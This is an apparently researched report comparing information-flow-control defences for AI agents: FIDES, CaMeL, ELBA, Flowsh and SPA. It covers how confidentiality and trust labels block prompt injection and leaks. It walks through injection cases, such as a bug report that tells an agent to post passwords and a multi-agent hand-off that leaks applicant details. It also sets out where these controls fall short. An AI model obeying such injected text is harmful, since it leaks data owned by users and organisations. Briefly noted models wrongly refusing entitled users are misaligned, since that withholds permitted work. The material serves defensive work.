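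Unlike a model, a policy engine should give the same result every time an attempt is repeated. It blocks a flow if its rules cover that flow and the software works, and otherwise lets it through, as when Copilot read confidential drafts despite the rules against it. Engineers can reproduce and fix a fault like that, whereas a leak that happens once in 200 tries is harder to find in testing and harder to confirm as fixed.

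### What a model can do that a label check cannot

The best argument for relying on the model is that labels contain only what somebody recorded. In Mahapatra's experiment, models received unmarked customer records in 160 trials and copied details into a message in only 5. A policy engine that treated unmarked data as unrestricted would have allowed copying in all 160. One that blocked everything unmarked would have protected the records but also blocked harmless files.

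A model can also judge who needs to know something. TLP:AMBER depends on that judgement, which staff lists capture poorly. An agent that has read the week's messages may detect that a colleague has moved to another case before anyone updates the list. The SudoBench results are a reason for caution, since models often refused people who were entitled to ask, but a newer model might do better.

Finally, a model can compare a text with its source. Label propagation gives every summary of the acquisition report the reader set {finance, legal}, whether it reveals the price or mentions only that a meeting took place. FlowSeal's reviewer could tell such texts apart often enough to raise the share of harmless tasks completed from zero to 72%. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar argue in *ACCESS DENIED INC* that simple filtering by clearance can harm both performance and privacy, and they propose testing whether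 models can apply access rules themselves.

The damage a model's mistakes can do depends on whether it may only add restrictions or may also lift them. Suppose a model reviews an email about the acquisition after a policy engine has checked it. If the model may only block, it could stop the email from going to someone in the reader set who works in finance but has no part in the deal. A mistake would delay some work or miss a leak that the engine had also missed, but the engine would still keep the report from the consultant. If the model may also overrule the engine, as FlowSeal's reviewer can, it could let a harmless note about the meeting reach the consultant. But the consultant would also receive the price whenever the model mistook a note that revealed it for a harmless one.

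## FIDES: carrying labels through an agent and checking each tool call

FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, uses fixed rules to decide what may leave, whereas FlowSeal leaves the final decision to a model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The model still chooses the agent's next step, but ordinary software labels everything the model reads and checks those labels before it runs a tool call. The researchers built FIDES mainly to stop prompt injection, and some of its rules would need to change before it could enforce a classification marking.

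### How labels reach the context

In FIDES's threat model, the user, the developer's instructions, the model and the tools are trusted. The attacker can alter some of the data that tools fetch, such as web pages and incoming email, and can observe the effects of some tool calls. The attacker cannot see the text that passes between the agent and the model, so FIDES does not treat the model's provider as a recipient.

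Each piece of data has a label (i, S), where i is its integrity, either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and S is the set of readers allowed to see it. The join of (i₁, S₁) and (i₂, S₂) has the reader set S₁ ∩ S₂ and is trusted only if both labels are. The simplest version of the algorithm has five steps.

1. The software gives the developer's instructions and the user's request the label (T, everyone), unless the developer chooses something stricter.
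2. The model reads the context and proposes a tool call. The call and each of its arguments take the context's label.
3. The policy engine compares these labels with the rules for that tool, then runs the call or refuses it.
4. The tool's result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and all the stored data the tool may have read. Anything the tool writes takes the same label, so a summary saved to a file is still restricted when the agent reopens it.
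5. The software adds the result to the context and replaces the context's label with the join of the old label and the result's.

A single result can carry several labels. In an email, the sender's address may be trusted because a mail server authenticated it, while the body is untrusted.

Label creep starts because the context's label never becomes less restrictive during a task. FIDES limits label creep by trying to keep restricted data out of the context.

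### Two rules for tool calls

Costa and colleagues propose two basic policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, calls them "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Suppose the agent proposes a call with label ℓ₀ and arguments with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ.

- **Trusted action.** A call with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if ℓ₀ ⊕ ℓ₁ ⊕ … ⊕ ℓₙ has integrity T. In other words, nothing untrusted influenced the decision or the arguments.
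- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data with label (i, S) to a set of recipients R may run only if R ⊆ S. Every recipient must already be allowed to read the data.

The organisation from the TLP example has staff members a and b and a client k. A trusted internal report has the reader set {a, b}. Staff member a asks the agent to read the report and email a summary to b and k, and the engine applies the permitted-flow rule to every email.

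| Step | Context label afterwards | Engine's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The request from a arrives | (T, everyone) | No call to check |
| The agent reads the report | (T, {a, b}) | Allowed, because reading sends nothing out |
| It emails a summary to b | (T, {a, b}) | Allowed, because b is in {a, b} |
| It emails the summary to k | (T, {a, b}) | Denied, because k is not in {a, b} |
| It emails k that the office is closed on Friday | (T, {a, b}) | Denied for the same reason |

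The last denial is unnecessary, since the message is unrelated to the report. The engine cannot detect this because the model wrote the message after reading the report.

Sending an email is both an action with consequences and a flow of data, so the developer must decide how to combine the rules. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues let the agent send an email or chat message if it passed either rule, so a message that broke the permitted-flow rule could still go out if nothing untrusted had entered the context. The reasoning is that no attacker can have influenced such a message, so the user presumably meant to release the information. Researchers call this kind of release robust declassification.

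That reasoning works against prompt injection, but it does not enforce the marking. Every label in the table has integrity T, so the either-rule policy would have let the agent send the summary to k. It would also have let the agent send the lawyer's email about the acquisition to the outside consultant, if the context held only the report and the request. The lawyer may not have noticed the consultant on the mailing list, and in any case only the head of finance could lift finance's restriction. For two other sinks in the experiments, sharing a file and posting a web page, the engine checked only that the context was trusted, not the reader sets.

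An example rule in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. The paper's system, FORGE, records which messages and tool results each action depends on, and the rule blocks an outgoing message only if it depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Either FIDES or FORGE could enforce a marking if its policy required every recipient to be in the reader set, whether or not the context included untrusted input, and let only the data's owner make exceptions.

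### Holding a report in a variable

FIDES can also store a tool result under a name, such as v, and show the model only the name. The model can use v as an argument in a later tool call, and FIDES substitutes the contents after the model has written the call. The engine checks the label on the contents separately from the label on the call. In the published algorithm, FIDES hides a result, or a single field of one, whenever adding it to the context would make the context's label more restrictive.

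If the agent fetches the report as before and the software stores it in v, the context keeps the label (T, everyone), and different calls remain possible.

| Next call | Report in the context | Report held in v |
|---|---|---|
| Email the whole report to b | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email the whole report to k | Denied | Denied |
| Email k that the office is closed on Friday | Denied | Allowed |

The report is as well protected as before, and the harmless message now goes through. But the model hasn't read the report, so it can't summarise it. It could inspect v, but that would put the text into the context, narrow the context's reader set to {a, b} and block all further email to k.

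The alternative is a second, "quarantined" model. FIDES takes this from the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The quarantined model has no tools, and it receives only a question and the variables that the question concerns. In the example, the work goes as follows:

1. The main model asks the quarantined model to summarise v.
2. The quarantined model reads the report and writes a summary.
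3. The software stores the summary in a new variable, w, with the join of the labels on the main context and v. Here that is (T, {a, b}).
4. The main model asks to email w to b, and the engine allows it. If it asks to email w to k, the engine refuses.

Unlike FlowSeal's second model, the quarantined model does not control where its answer goes, so an error may make the summary wrong but cannot let more people read it. Instructions hidden in the source could make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. Those instructions could not make it send an email, and the main model would never read them.

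Hiding data because it is confidential is still mostly limited to the published algorithm. In their tests, Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data, and Microsoft's product automatically hides only untrusted results. Both would put this example's report into the context because it is trusted. The rules would still protect the report, but they would also block the message about Friday.

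### Answers with a narrow type

Some tasks depend on what the hidden data contains. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The main model's next step depends on whether the emails contain a request, but reading them would expose the model to any injected instructions.

Costa and colleagues let the main model send the quarantined model a question and fix the type of the answer in advance. If the type is Boolean, the software restricts the quarantined model's output to true or false. The main model then reads that value. If it is true, the main model has the quarantined model extract the date and the names, and passes them to the calendar tool in a variable without reading them.

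The type becomes part of the label. Types form their own lattice, ordered by how much information they can carry, with Booleans lowest, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. A developer can write a rule that accepts an untrusted Boolean in the context of a consequential action but refuses untrusted free text. An attacker who controls the emails may still cause a wrong answer, and so a false calendar entry, but cannot pass a new instruction through a Boolean. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which rebuilt FIDES as a baseline for testing other defences, lets the planning model see only Booleans and choices from fixed lists.

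The same device can declassify confidential data, but this needs more care. A Boolean carries at most one bit, but that bit can reveal the whole secret, as would the answer to "Does the report recommend the acquisition?", which the consultant should not get. Several answers together can reveal more, since n yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities. Twenty can identify any whole number from 0 to 1,048,575, a range that might cover a price in thousands of pounds. A rule that releases every Boolean would therefore need to limit how many an agent can request, and the owner of the data would still have to approve the questions.

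The size of an answer is a reasonable measure of the risk to integrity, because an attack needs enough text to carry its instructions. The risk to confidentiality depends more on which question is being answered, and the answer's type doesn't record that.

### What the checks guarantee

The formal confidentiality guarantee is called explicit secrecy. The stored data has a public part and a secret part, and d₁ ~ d₂ means that two versions of the data have the same public part. Let g be the combined effect on the data of all the tool calls in a run that started from d₁. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if g(d₁) ~ g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ ~ d₂. In other words, the same calls would have produced the same public data even if the secrets had been different. The calls therefore can't copy a price from a secret report into a public file, because a different price would produce a different file.

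The definition ignores why the agent chose its sequence of calls, so it does not rule out Denning's implicit flows. Suppose the agent has downloaded a public brochure, which the software holds in a variable with the label (U, everyone) because it came from the web. Staff member a then says, "If the report recommends renewing k's contract, send k the brochure." The agent reads the report into its context, finds the recommendation and emails k the brochure without adding any text. The permitted-flow rule allows the email because anyone may read the brochure. If k knows about the arrangement, k can infer the recommendation from receiving the brochure.

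The engine could close this gap by also checking the label on the call, which is (T, {a, b}) because the model chose to make the call after reading the report. Costa and colleagues decided against enforcing noninterference this way because, they argue, it would nearly ban any publicly visible action once an agent might have read something secret. Explicit secrecy also does not cover signals in the timing or size of network traffic. Holding the report in a variable does prevent the brochure leak, as long as the main model never inspects the report or gets an answer drawn from it.

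FIDES can also enforce safety properties. A safety property here is a rule, such as "never publish a file before a reviewer has approved it", whose violation shows up in a finite record of actions. The engine can record past calls and refuse a new one that would break the rule. The policies in the paper depend only on the latest call and its labels, but Costa and colleagues say that adding the history is straightforward.

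These guarantees cover what the agent does with data, not the quality of its work. For example, an injected sentence may lead a travel agent to recommend a particular hotel. FIDES would label the recommendation untrusted but, under the paper's policies, still show it to the user.

The guarantees also depend on several conditions:

- **The labels are right.** If someone gives the report the label (T, everyone), the engine will let k have it. Costa and colleagues took the readers of an email to be its sender and recipients, although someone may since have shared it more widely.
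- **The tools are honest.** A file reader that returns the wrong label, or a mail tool that quietly copies its messages elsewhere, defeats the engine. Kolluri and colleagues also exclude attacks hidden in the descriptions of tools.
- **The engine sees every sink.** That includes address lookups and links, so in the AgentDojo tests the flow check failed any outgoing message that contained an untrusted link.

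By default, FIDES does not check two sinks, the model and the agent's reply to its user. The reply needs a check in a shared Teams channel, where Channel Agent's answers can reach people who are not allowed to read the source. Queries to a hosted model need one if the organisation counts the model's provider as a recipient of TLP:AMBER information. Costa and colleagues note that the engine can run its check before the agent queries the model or answers.

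### Tests on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024, tests agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals, and it hides the attacker's instructions in data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues paired the tasks in each setting with the attacker goals for that setting, using an attack that names the agent's own tools.

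With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either. The rules therefore provide the security, and the variables let the agent do some of the work that the rules would otherwise block. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES with checks on, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after inspection because the scoring treats some attacks as successful once the agent requests a tool, even if the engine refuses the request.

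AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This made the labels unusually well placed, since a company has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will write. The result confirms that the engine blocks forbidden calls when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often a company would get them right.

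The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four settings.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, checks off | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| Basic agent, checks on | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0 | 60.8 |

Under the same checks, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1. With the checks off, hiding data reduced task completion by 6.3 points with o1 and by 23.7 with GPT-4o, which mixed up variable names and did not use the quarantined model consistently. The comparison between an unprotected basic agent and FIDES with checks on is more relevant to a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES, and these differed by 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1.

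Many tasks failed because the rules worked as intended. Several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the engine refused the payment. Some tasks succeeded only by accident. One agent, asked to change a password if a transaction looked suspicious, judged by the amount alone and never opened the hidden description, so the context stayed trusted and the engine allowed the change.

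These figures don't measure how much enforcing markings reduces task completion. The engine let emails and chat messages through if they passed either rule, and a policy that always required permitted flow would have blocked at least as many. The tests also didn't use typed answers, which might have let the agent complete more tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4o and o1 but has also been superseded. Without any human approvals, FIDES completed 57.1% of tasks, and a basic agent under the same checks completed 43.4%. FIDES kept its advantage, but it did no better with GPT-5 than it had with o1. This comparison is rough because the results come from two studies. Completion rose to 72.7% with Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the labels and rules.

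Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use a web browser. Attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website, but never diverted Prudentia. The tasks were easy to protect because the agent never had to read the hidden text to post a comment or vote for a post.

FORGE offers a different way to recover lost work, because its policies can use an action's history, such as whether someone approved it. FIDES relies instead on a label that summarizes everything in the context. Palumbo and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, FORGE was about as secure as information-flow control and completed substantially more tasks.

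### The version in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and announced it in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft's documentation describes the feature as experimental and available only in Python. Its main example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

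1. The agent reads a public bug report. Hidden at the end is an instruction to open a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The reading tool labels the whole report untrusted and public.
2. Suppose the model obeys and opens the file. The file tool labels the contents trusted and private, so the context is now untrusted and private.
3. The model tries to post the passwords. The developer has set the comment tool to accept nothing above public, so the engine refuses, or asks the user if the developer has chosen that setting.

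If the hidden instruction had been to overwrite a file, the engine would have stopped that too, because the developer has prohibited calls to the file-writing tool from untrusted contexts.

The software passes labels along automatically, but the developer has to write code that labels the data each tool brings in. The developer also has to give each tool that sends or changes something a limit on the confidentiality it accepts, a ban on untrusted contexts, or both. To honour Purview sensitivity labels or TLP colours, a developer would have to write code that translates them into the software's own labels. Microsoft says the application developer is responsible for securing data flows and configuring tools. To help, it provides a trial mode that tracks labels and logs violations without blocking anything.

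The documentation says that output from unlabelled tools counts as untrusted and public by default, and calls this failing closed. The launch post says it counts as trusted and public. Under both descriptions, the data is public, so the default fails open for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label the tool that fetches the acquisition report, the engine will treat the report as fit for anyone. A developer can change the default to private, but this also blocks harmless data from every other unlabelled tool.

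A larger obstacle is that the documented confidentiality labels are three ranked levels: public, private and user identity, the last for personal data and credentials. This ranking can't represent TLP's AMBER and GREEN, or separate labels for separate departments. A fixed limit also doesn't suit a mail tool, whose recipients change with every message. A public limit would stop the agent from sending a private report to the report's own authors, while a private limit would let it send the report to a competitor. A developer could build separate tools for internal and outside mail, which would keep the report from the consultant but not from procurement.

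Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an open-source prototype that does use reader sets. The prototype is a gateway between an agent and its tools that attaches labels, including lists of readers, to requests and results. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in Alex's inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the reader set {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the reply can't go to Marco without Alex's approval.

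The gateway's sample policy for Teams looks up a channel's current members and compares them with the message's permitted readers, a check that Channel Agent lacks. But it does this only when the context is untrusted. In a trusted context it allows any message, as the AgentDojo policy did, so an agent that had read only a trusted internal report could still post it to a channel full of people who aren't permitted to read it. When the comparison does fail, the policy leaves the decision to the user, who may have no authority to release the information. A company could fix both problems by rewriting the policy, since the rules are ordinary code.

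Labels sent this way also have no effect unless the agent software acts on them. Microsoft designed the format so that software unaware of the labels can still use the same tools. This makes adoption easier, but such software ignores the restrictions. GitHub's own connector can already label what it returns. It marks content from private repositories as private and trusted, which is reasonable only if everyone who can write to the repository is trustworthy. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for checking the labels, but Microsoft says this support does not yet cover every tool.

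An organisation has to trust the enforcement software itself. Microsoft (2026) reported that on 17 November 2026 somebody uploaded two unauthorised versions of the Agent Framework package containing code for stealing credentials. Installing either one would have put hostile code in the same program as the policy engine, where labels could not restrict what it did. Microsoft took the framework's source repository offline, and on 25 November it had no date for restoring it.

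## Tracking labels in programs, shells and stored memory: CaMeL, Flowsh and SPA

FIDES labels an agent's context and the variables its software holds during a task. Data can also move without entering the context, as when an agent copies a file with a shell command or saves a note to use next week. A tracker that follows only the conversation then loses the label. Three research systems track labels outside the conversation. CaMeL carries them through programs, Flowsh through shell commands and files, and SPA through memory that lasts from one request to the next.

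### CaMeL: labels on the values in a program

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It fixes a weakness in the dual-model pattern. In that pattern, a main model plans while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. Willison (2025) illustrates the weakness in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, that model may return the attacker's address, and the document goes there even though the main model never read the attacker's text.

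In CaMeL, the main model writes the whole program before the agent reads any data. Suppose the lawyer asks the agent to send finance a summary of the acquisition report and to tell the outside consultant that the office is closed on Friday. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
report  = read_file("acquisition report")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", report)
send_email(to=finance, body=summary)
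send_email(to=consultant, body="The office is closed on Friday.")
```

The work then goes as follows:

1. The main model receives the lawyer's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, so `report` gets the reader set {finance, legal}.
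3. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. The quarantined model's answer is no exception, so `summary` also gets {finance, legal}.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that examines the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

Under a policy that requires every recipient to be in the reader set, the interpreter sends both emails. It would have refused if the program had addressed the summary to the consultant. A tracker with one label for the whole conversation would have blocked the message about Friday too, once the report was in the context. CaMeL can safely send that message because the main model wrote its text before anyone opened the report. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses CaMeL's method in a small formal language with a noninterference theorem, under which changes to untrusted data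 cannot influence any value that tests as trusted.

CaMeL also bears on whether a model's provider is a recipient. Willison points out that the main model's provider receives the request but none of the files. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a smaller model on the organisation's own computers might be able to do it. An organisation that is not allowed to send TLP:AMBER reports to a provider could then use a hosted model for planning, as long as the request contains nothing restricted.

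With CaMeL, the organisation has to trust the interpreter, the policies, the user's request and the developer's instructions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) says that CaMeL also treats the output of some tools as trusted, and that it can label parts of one result differently. For example, the user and the people invited might be allowed to read a calendar entry, while its description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it.

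### What CaMeL costs, and where it loses a label

Tests by other researchers confirm that CaMeL stops attacks but differ on how many ordinary tasks it completes. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a competing defence, reports that none of 629 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the competing system. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. In at least 22 of the 48 tasks CaMeL failed, the policies allowed a program that did not do what the user wanted.

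Better models should write better programs, but the interpreter will still block any call the policies forbid. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL with four more capable models on the 21 AgentDojo tasks set in Slack. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks with policies off and 4 to 6 with policies on. Most of the loss on these tasks therefore came from the policies, not from planning in advance.

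CaMeL can lose a label when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents: one that coordinated the work, one that read a database and one that sent messages. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. This let an instruction hidden in the database reach the messaging agent's main model, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

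A reader set would be lost in the same way, because the messaging agent has no label for text that arrives inside its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending data separately from instructions, with its labels attached. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. The tests used no security policies, so these figures measure hijacked plans, not breaches of a marking.

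Some tasks do not fit a program written in advance. Data can decide which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add a step that the main model did not include. Such a program therefore cannot carry out a request like "Read the partner's memo and do what it asks." *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) adds that CaMeL's form of Python doesn't let the model define functions, which limits the programs it can write.

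CaMeL's policies also apply to one call at a time, but an organisation might want a rule about the order of calls, such as requiring the agent to obtain the source's permission before it sends an AMBER report outside. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check such rules by examining the program before it runs. Their version caught all seven of the deliberately unsafe plans they made for a security team's agent, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Reader sets are still checked at run time, because who can open a file may not be known until then.

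### Language-Based Agent Control: checks built into a programming language

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou and colleagues, first posted May 2026) describes ELBA, a system in which the model writes programs in Haskell. A Haskell program's type shows what effects it may have, such as writing files or sending messages. The developer chooses a type that permits only operations with a label check. If a program bypasses these operations, the type checker rejects it before it runs.

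LIO, an existing Haskell library, checks labels while the program runs. It keeps a current label, makes it more restrictive as the program reads data, and stops any write that the label forbids. The types ensure that the program cannot bypass these checks.

Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets an agent read data partway through a task and ask another model what to do next. That model works under the same rules or stricter ones. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but it took roughly three times as long.

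Zhou and colleagues also attacked both systems with their policies switched off. All four models resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack, in every style of attack tested. A company that relied on this result might conclude that it did not need the policies. The researchers then simulated a worst case for ELBA by replacing a model's real task with the attacker's instructions whenever it was about to read the injected text. The table shows the results out of 735 runs for each model.

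| Model | Attacks that succeeded, policies off | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 310 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 275 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 114 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 195 | 494 | 294 |

With policies on, no attack succeeded, even when the model obeyed the attacker. The standard attacks had measured how well the models resisted known wording, but the next attack could be worded differently.

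### Flowsh: labels that stay with files

A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and many agents use one to search, convert and package files. One command can start several programs and open files that its text never mentions, so software cannot reliably work out its effects by reading it. Suppose the lawyer's agent runs these commands:

```
cp acquisition_report.txt work.txt
grep -i "price" work.txt > notes.txt
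gzip notes.txt
```

The commands copy the report, keep only the lines that mention a price, and compress those lines into a file called notes.txt.gz. None of them prints the text, so the report never enters the agent's context. The compressed file has a new name and no banner, and a filter that searches for words cannot find any in it. If the agent then uploads the file, a tracker that labels only the context would not block the upload.

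*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell that would keep the label {finance, legal} on every file in this example. Its team includes several of the designers of FIDES.

1. The agent passes Flowsh a command and the label of its context. Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox that holds file changes in a temporary layer and sends all network traffic through a proxy.
2. A monitor in the operating system records every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens. Flowsh joins the labels of those files to the command's label.
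3. Before the proxy forwards a network request, Flowsh checks whether data with the command's label may go to that server. It blocks a forbidden request, and the agent can ask the user to approve another try.
4. When the command ends, Flowsh checks the file changes. If a rule forbids any of them, the user accepts or rejects them all together.
5. Flowsh stores the command's final label with each new or changed file on the disk, where later commands will find it, even in another session. Anything the command printed gets the same label.

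Flowsh labels file names separately from file contents, since a name can reveal a plan. A file with no stored label gets a default label, which in the sample configuration lets only the user read the file. This is safer for confidentiality than the default in Microsoft's Agent Framework, which treats data from an unlabelled tool as public.

Kim and colleagues trust the model, the tool descriptions, the configuration and the rest of the user's computer. Programs outside the sandbox can change a file's label. A permitted upload sends the file's contents without its label, so the receiving system has to label the file again.

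The evaluation used GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar, and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The researchers ran every task three times. When a defence could not guarantee that an action was safe, it referred the decision to a simulated user who always judged correctly.

| Set-up | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
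|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every command | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Flowsh with approvals | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |
| Flowsh, forbidden actions blocked | 58.8% | 0 | 61.8% | 0 |

Kim and colleagues also gave a simulated attacker complete control of the model's output once hostile text reached it. Without approvals, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks, while an unrestricted sandbox let all 51 through. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer with Flowsh.

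Fewer requests may help users read each one. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is far from the simulated user's perfect judgement. Even a careful lawyer could not properly approve an upload of notes.txt.gz, because only finance may lift the restriction.

The tested rules would not have stopped that upload if the report was trusted and the agent had read nothing untrusted. They let a command send data to any server when only trusted data had influenced the command, much as the FIDES tests did with email. An administrator can remove this permission from the configuration. Kim and colleagues expect that removing it would catch leaks caused by the model's own mistakes, but might also lead to more approvals and fewer completed tasks.

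When a command finishes, Flowsh ends every program the command started, so an agent can't leave a web server running while it does something else. This restriction accounted for 21 of the 86 failed runs on Terminal-Bench when approvals were available. Flowsh's labels can also be too strict. If one command writes a public file and then opens the acquisition report, the public file gets the label {finance, legal}, because Flowsh ignores the order of reads and writes within a command.

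### SPA: labels on an agent's memory

Suppose the lawyer asks the agent on Monday to save the key dates from the acquisition report. The agent stores a note with the dates of the board vote and the public announcement. On Thursday the lawyer asks it to suggest a week for a training session with the outside consultant. The agent finds the note and drafts an email to the consultant saying that two days are impossible because of the vote and the announcement. Nobody opened the report on Thursday, so if the note has no label, the system treats the new conversation as unrestricted and sends the email.

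*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) addresses the same route for attacks. In its example, an agent saves the details of a supplier's invoice on Monday, including an account number planted by an attacker, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The system plans how to carry out each request before it reads any data, and it keeps labels on whatever it stores.

1. The planning model receives the new request, the available tools and a description of each stored result. The description gives the result's format and purpose but not its contents.
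2. The model writes a complete plan from six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask a quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list.
3. Software works out the label of every value in the plan, restoring the stored label of anything retrieved. If a tool call would break a rule, the software rejects the entire plan before any tool runs.
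4. An interpreter follows the approved plan exactly.
5. The software stores the results with their labels for later requests.

On Thursday, the plan would retrieve the note, have the quarantined model draft an email and send the draft to the consultant. The draft inherits the labels {finance, legal} from the note, so SPA rejects the plan if the mail tool is allowed to send only public data. SPA does not prompt the model for a revised plan, because repeated attempts might produce one that passes.

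SPA also prevents the leak that FIDES allows when an agent's choice to email a public brochure reveals what a restricted report recommends. SPA gives every step inside a branch the label of the data that decides the branch, so the email takes on the report's restriction and SPA rejects the plan.

The descriptions of stored results are fairly safe to show the planning model, since it wrote them before the software fetched the data. But it also receives records of the user's earlier requests. If the lawyer typed the announcement date into Monday's request, the model could copy it into Thursday's plan, where it would get the label SPA gives to requests. The organisation would have to make that label restrictive enough for anything a user might type.

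Girrens and Wang trust the user's requests, the labels and rules the organisation sets for each tool, and the link between a tool's name and the software behind it. They assume an attacker may control what a tool returns or the tool itself.

SPA was tested with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on a version of it that splits each task into two to five successive requests.

| | Completed, label checks off | Completed, label checks on |
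|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 52.6% | 27.8% |
| Successive requests | 60.8% | 33.0% |

With SPA's checks on, no attack succeeded on single requests. On successive requests, 0.2% succeeded, but this figure includes two runs whose plans SPA had rejected. When a request needed a result stored by an earlier one, its plan retrieved that result 89.9% of the time, so the model could usually find stored results even though their contents were hidden from it.

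The attacks barely tested the memory, since they succeeded in only 0.6% of runs even with the checks off and stored contents shown to the planner. Girrens and Wang call for attacks designed to lie dormant in storage. The loss of completed tasks is also weak evidence about confidentiality markings, because most rejected plans failed an integrity rule, typically by passing untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data.

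### Precision, unforeseen steps and the work of writing policies

The systems differ in how finely they label data and when they check it.

| | CaMeL | Flowsh | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has its own label | Each value in a program | Each file, and each command as a whole | Each value in a plan |
| When the check happens | Before each tool call | Before each network request, and after each command for files | Before the plan starts |
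| Can the agent read data and then choose a new step? | No, only a branch written in advance | Yes | No, only a branch written in advance |
| What someone has to write | A policy for each tool and rules for labelling results | Labels for files and servers, and limits for each destination | A set of labels, and input and output labels for each tool |

CaMeL is the most precise of the three for email because its policy can compare the actual recipients with the reader set at the time of the call. SPA checks the plan before the tools return any results, so each tool has one fixed limit. A limit that keeps the acquisition summary from the consultant also keeps it from finance, unless the organisation provides a separate tool for internal mail. SPA also gives a file-reading tool one basic output label, which cannot reflect the marking on the particular file it opens. Flowsh reads each file's own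 label, but it treats a server as a single destination, even if the server holds data for many people.

Flowsh suits a task such as "read the report and follow up on whatever it recommends", because the agent can read the report before deciding what to do. The agent's context then takes the report's label, and so do the commands that follow. CaMeL and SPA avoid this build-up of labels by hiding the report's contents from the planner, but they can handle the task only if the model guesses the possible recommendations beforehand. Planning in advance may be less limiting than it seems. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer's screen and found that many benchmark tasks that appeared to need constant reactions could be planned from the start, although dependence on data was the main limit.

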